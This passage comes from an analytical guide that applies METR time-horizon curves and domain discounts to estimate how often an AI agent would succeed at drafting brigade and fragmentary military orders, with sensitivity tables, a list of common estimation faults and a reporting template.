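|---|---|
| 16 h | 17% |
| 32 h | 27% |
| 64 h | 40% |
| 102 h | 50% |
| 530 h | 80% |

If the 50% horizon doubled to 32 hours while the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1, the exponent would fall to 0.59 and the reading would be 33% instead of 27%.

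Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original plot. At that pace, horizons would go from 16 to 102 hours in about 11 months and reach 530 hours in about 20. Staff work would probably improve more slowly. Naam argues that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. If he is right, the discount for real work grows along with the horizon, and an analyst who updates the horizon but not the discount will be too optimistic.

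### Which input moves the result most

The table starts from the single-person reading of 102 hours and changes one input at a time. The 80% horizon changes with the 50% horizon. The last three rows apply a domain discount.

| Change | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-hour horizon, 15 people, no discount) | 17% | 1.2% |
| Horizon halved to 8 h | 10% | 0.01% |
| Horizon doubled to 32 h | 27% | 11% |
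| Headcount halved (52.5 single-person hours) | 27% | 10% |
| Headcount doubled (201 single-person hours) | 11% | 0.02% |
| Discount of 10 | 2.9% | practically 0 |
| Discount halved to 5 | 5.1% | practically 0 |
| Discount doubled to 20 | 1.6% | practically 0 |

Halving or doubling any of the three inputs has almost the same effect, because the curve depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length. The domain discount therefore matters most, because its true value is the least certain.

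It is reasonable to test the horizon at half and double its estimated value. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

The same guide offers two rough checks on the assumed headcount of 15. It lists ten officers whom a commander normally needs to develop a single course of action quickly, including those for intelligence, fires, engineering and electromagnetic warfare. Its table of who writes each part of an order lists about twenty sections and specialists at brigade level, including the chaplain and the lawyer. The single-person time is 69 hours with ten people and 135 hours with twenty, which gives readings of 23% and 14% respectively. Varying the headcount within the range that doctrine suggests therefore changes the reading by less than ten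 percentage points.

The discount could be anywhere from 1, which gives a reading of 17%, to 50 or more, which gives a reading below 1%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers another way to set it. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while the example curve predicts about 81% for tasks of that length. The curve would match the 46% result if its horizon were a little over two hours, a discount of about 7. The results on four-to-eight-hour tasks imply a discount of about 6. Either discount puts the brigade order near 4%. The discount is probably larger, since OpenAI's agents in October were presumably stronger than the model METR measured in the spring.

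OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests that a single discount won't suit every step. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If those tasks were all of similar length, the horizons for the first and last would differ by a factor of about 18. The seven steps of a brigade order are at least as varied as this technical work at one company. A discount also can't represent outright failure, because the curve gives every task some chance of success however large the discount. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. If designing a course of action turns out to be like designing an evaluation, 2.9% is still too high.

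An estimate should also state the 80% horizon, because it too changes the predicted success rate. If the 80% horizon doubled to 6.2 hours while the 50% horizon stayed at 16, the curve would become steeper and the predicted success rate on the order would fall from 17% to 6%. If it halved, the rate would rise to 25%. An agent that is more reliable on shorter tasks thus gets a lower predicted success rate on the order, which is an artifact of fitting a symmetrical curve and reading it far beyond its midpoint. A doubling is plausible, because METR found that reasonable alternative fits raise the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100%.

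Errors in several inputs can also add up. The reading is 40% with a 32-hour horizon and half the headcount, and 6% with an 8-hour horizon and double the headcount.

### A fragmentary order drafted in an hour

During fighting, a brigade mostly changes orders it has already issued. Suppose the brigade commander moves a boundary between two battalions, and one operations officer drafts the fragmentary order in an hour. Planning time, human-hours and single-person time are then all one hour, so the conversion is the same whichever one is used.

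| Reading | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| One task of an hour | 91% | 96% |
| Four tasks of 15 minutes in a row | 89% | 96% |
| 90 minutes, with a second officer's half-hour check counted as work | 88% | 94% |
| Horizon halved to 8 h | 85% | 92% |
| Discount of 10 | 60% | 65% |

All rows but the last fall between 85% and 96%. The two curves nearly agree because the task is much shorter than the horizon, and splitting it into four pieces hardly changes the result. Splitting would matter a little more if Nguyen and Fithian are right that software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for agents. Each 15-minute piece would then succeed about as often as a half-hour task, 95% of the time, and all four would succeed 81% of the time.

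The domain discount is again the input that can change the conclusion. The one-hour figure is also weak, because it assumes an officer who knows the current order, the ground and the two battalion commanders, while METR's scale uses newcomers' times. If an outsider with only the files needed five hours, the estimated success rate would be 73% on the logistic curve and 81% under the half-life model. For a short order, finding out what a newcomer needs to read may improve the estimate more than refining the curve would.

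The hour can also cover two different jobs. The U.S. Army guide notes that commanders issue some fragmentary orders by voice before the written version. If the commander has already told both battalions where the new boundary runs, the officer is mostly transcribing. If the officer has to choose the boundary, the same hour includes a tactical decision, and an agent's record on transcription is little evidence of how well it would make that decision.

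### Faults in other people's estimates

Any of the five faults below can appear in an estimate that looks careful. The figures are for the brigade order, and the third row uses a hypothetical agent that gets each of the seven steps right 95% of the time.

| Fault | Faulty figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time used as effort | 50% | 17% |
| Human-hours set against a single-person scale | 14% | 17% |
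| Per-step rate applied to steps of the wrong size | 12% | 70% |
| Hours and steps both penalised | 12% | 17% |
| 50% horizon read as reliability | "can write the order" | a stated percentage |

If an estimate treats clock time as effort, its result will change with the notice given, even when the attack is the same. With 8 hours' notice, the guide's timetable leaves two and a half hours to plan, and the faulty method gives the agent an 83% chance of success. With 96 hours' notice, it leaves 32 hours, and the chance drops to 36%. Another sign of this error is that the estimate omits the number of planners.

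Measuring task length in human-hours barely changes the brigade result on the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at that length, but it cuts the half-life result by a factor of six. The error on the logistic curve is larger for short tasks with a large audience. An hour-long briefing for 40 people counts as 40 human-hours, which gives a success rate of 32%, but one person could do the job in an hour, so the rate should be 91%. A task length that rises when more people attend the same meeting is a sign of this error.

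The number of steps multiplied by the length of the tasks on which a per-step success rate was measured should roughly equal the hours for the whole job. In the running case, a doctrinal step averages 14.6 single-person hours, so applying its success rate to 42 substeps describes a job of about 610 hours, six times too long. A substep averages 2.4 hours, so applying its rate to only seven steps describes a job of 17 hours, which is too short. An estimate that doesn't give the length of its test tasks can't be checked this way and shouldn't carry much weight.

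An estimate counts the same risk twice when the analyst takes the 17% success rate for a 102-hour task and then multiplies it by 0.95^7 because the order has seven steps. The 17% already includes the chance of failing at any step. The usual sign of this error is a final figure lower than either method gives alone. Splitting the 102 hours into seven tasks and multiplying their success rates does not double-count, because it uses each hour once, and it gives the low end of the range.

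The same double counting can occur in the adjustments. If an analyst multiplies the single-person time by five because the people METR timed are newcomers, the result is 510 hours and a reading of 5%. Applying only a discount of 10 gives 3%. Applying both gives 0.8%, but part of that drop counts the agent's missing background knowledge twice.

The last fault is to treat a 50% horizon as the length of task a model can complete reliably, often without stating a success rate. A typical argument is that a model with a 16-hour horizon can write the order because the brigade has 16 hours to plan. This also mistakes clock time for effort. For this agent, METR's formula gives a task length of 1.2 hours at a 90% success rate and 29 minutes at 95%. A 90% chance of success on the whole order would require a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours. Even the one-hour fragmentary order becomes risky if the brigade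 issues one a day. If each has a 91% chance of being sound and failures are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is 40%.

### A template for reporting an estimate

An estimate that fills in these four rows gives a reader enough to repeat the calculation and to find most of the faults above.

| Item | What to state | Brigade order | Fragmentary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The product, the steps it includes, and whether it counts as one task or several | One operation order, all seven steps, no human corrections; one task for the high end and seven for the low end | One boundary change, drafted as one task |
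| Source of hours | Single-person hours, with each input marked as doctrine, measurement or assumption | 102 h, from a third of 48 h (doctrine) and 15 people at 60% with 3 h of briefings (assumptions) | 1 h for an officer who knows the situation (assumption); 5 h for a newcomer (assumption) |
| Curve | The agent, the date, both horizons, the formula and any discount | Claude Mythos Preview, METR, May 2026; 16 h and 3.1 h; logistic; no discount, then 10 | The same |
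| Range | Both ends, and the choice that produces each | 1% (seven tasks) to 27% (one task, 32-hour horizon); with a discount of 10, at most 5% | 73% (newcomer's hours) to 91% (officer's hours); with a discount of 10, at most 60% |
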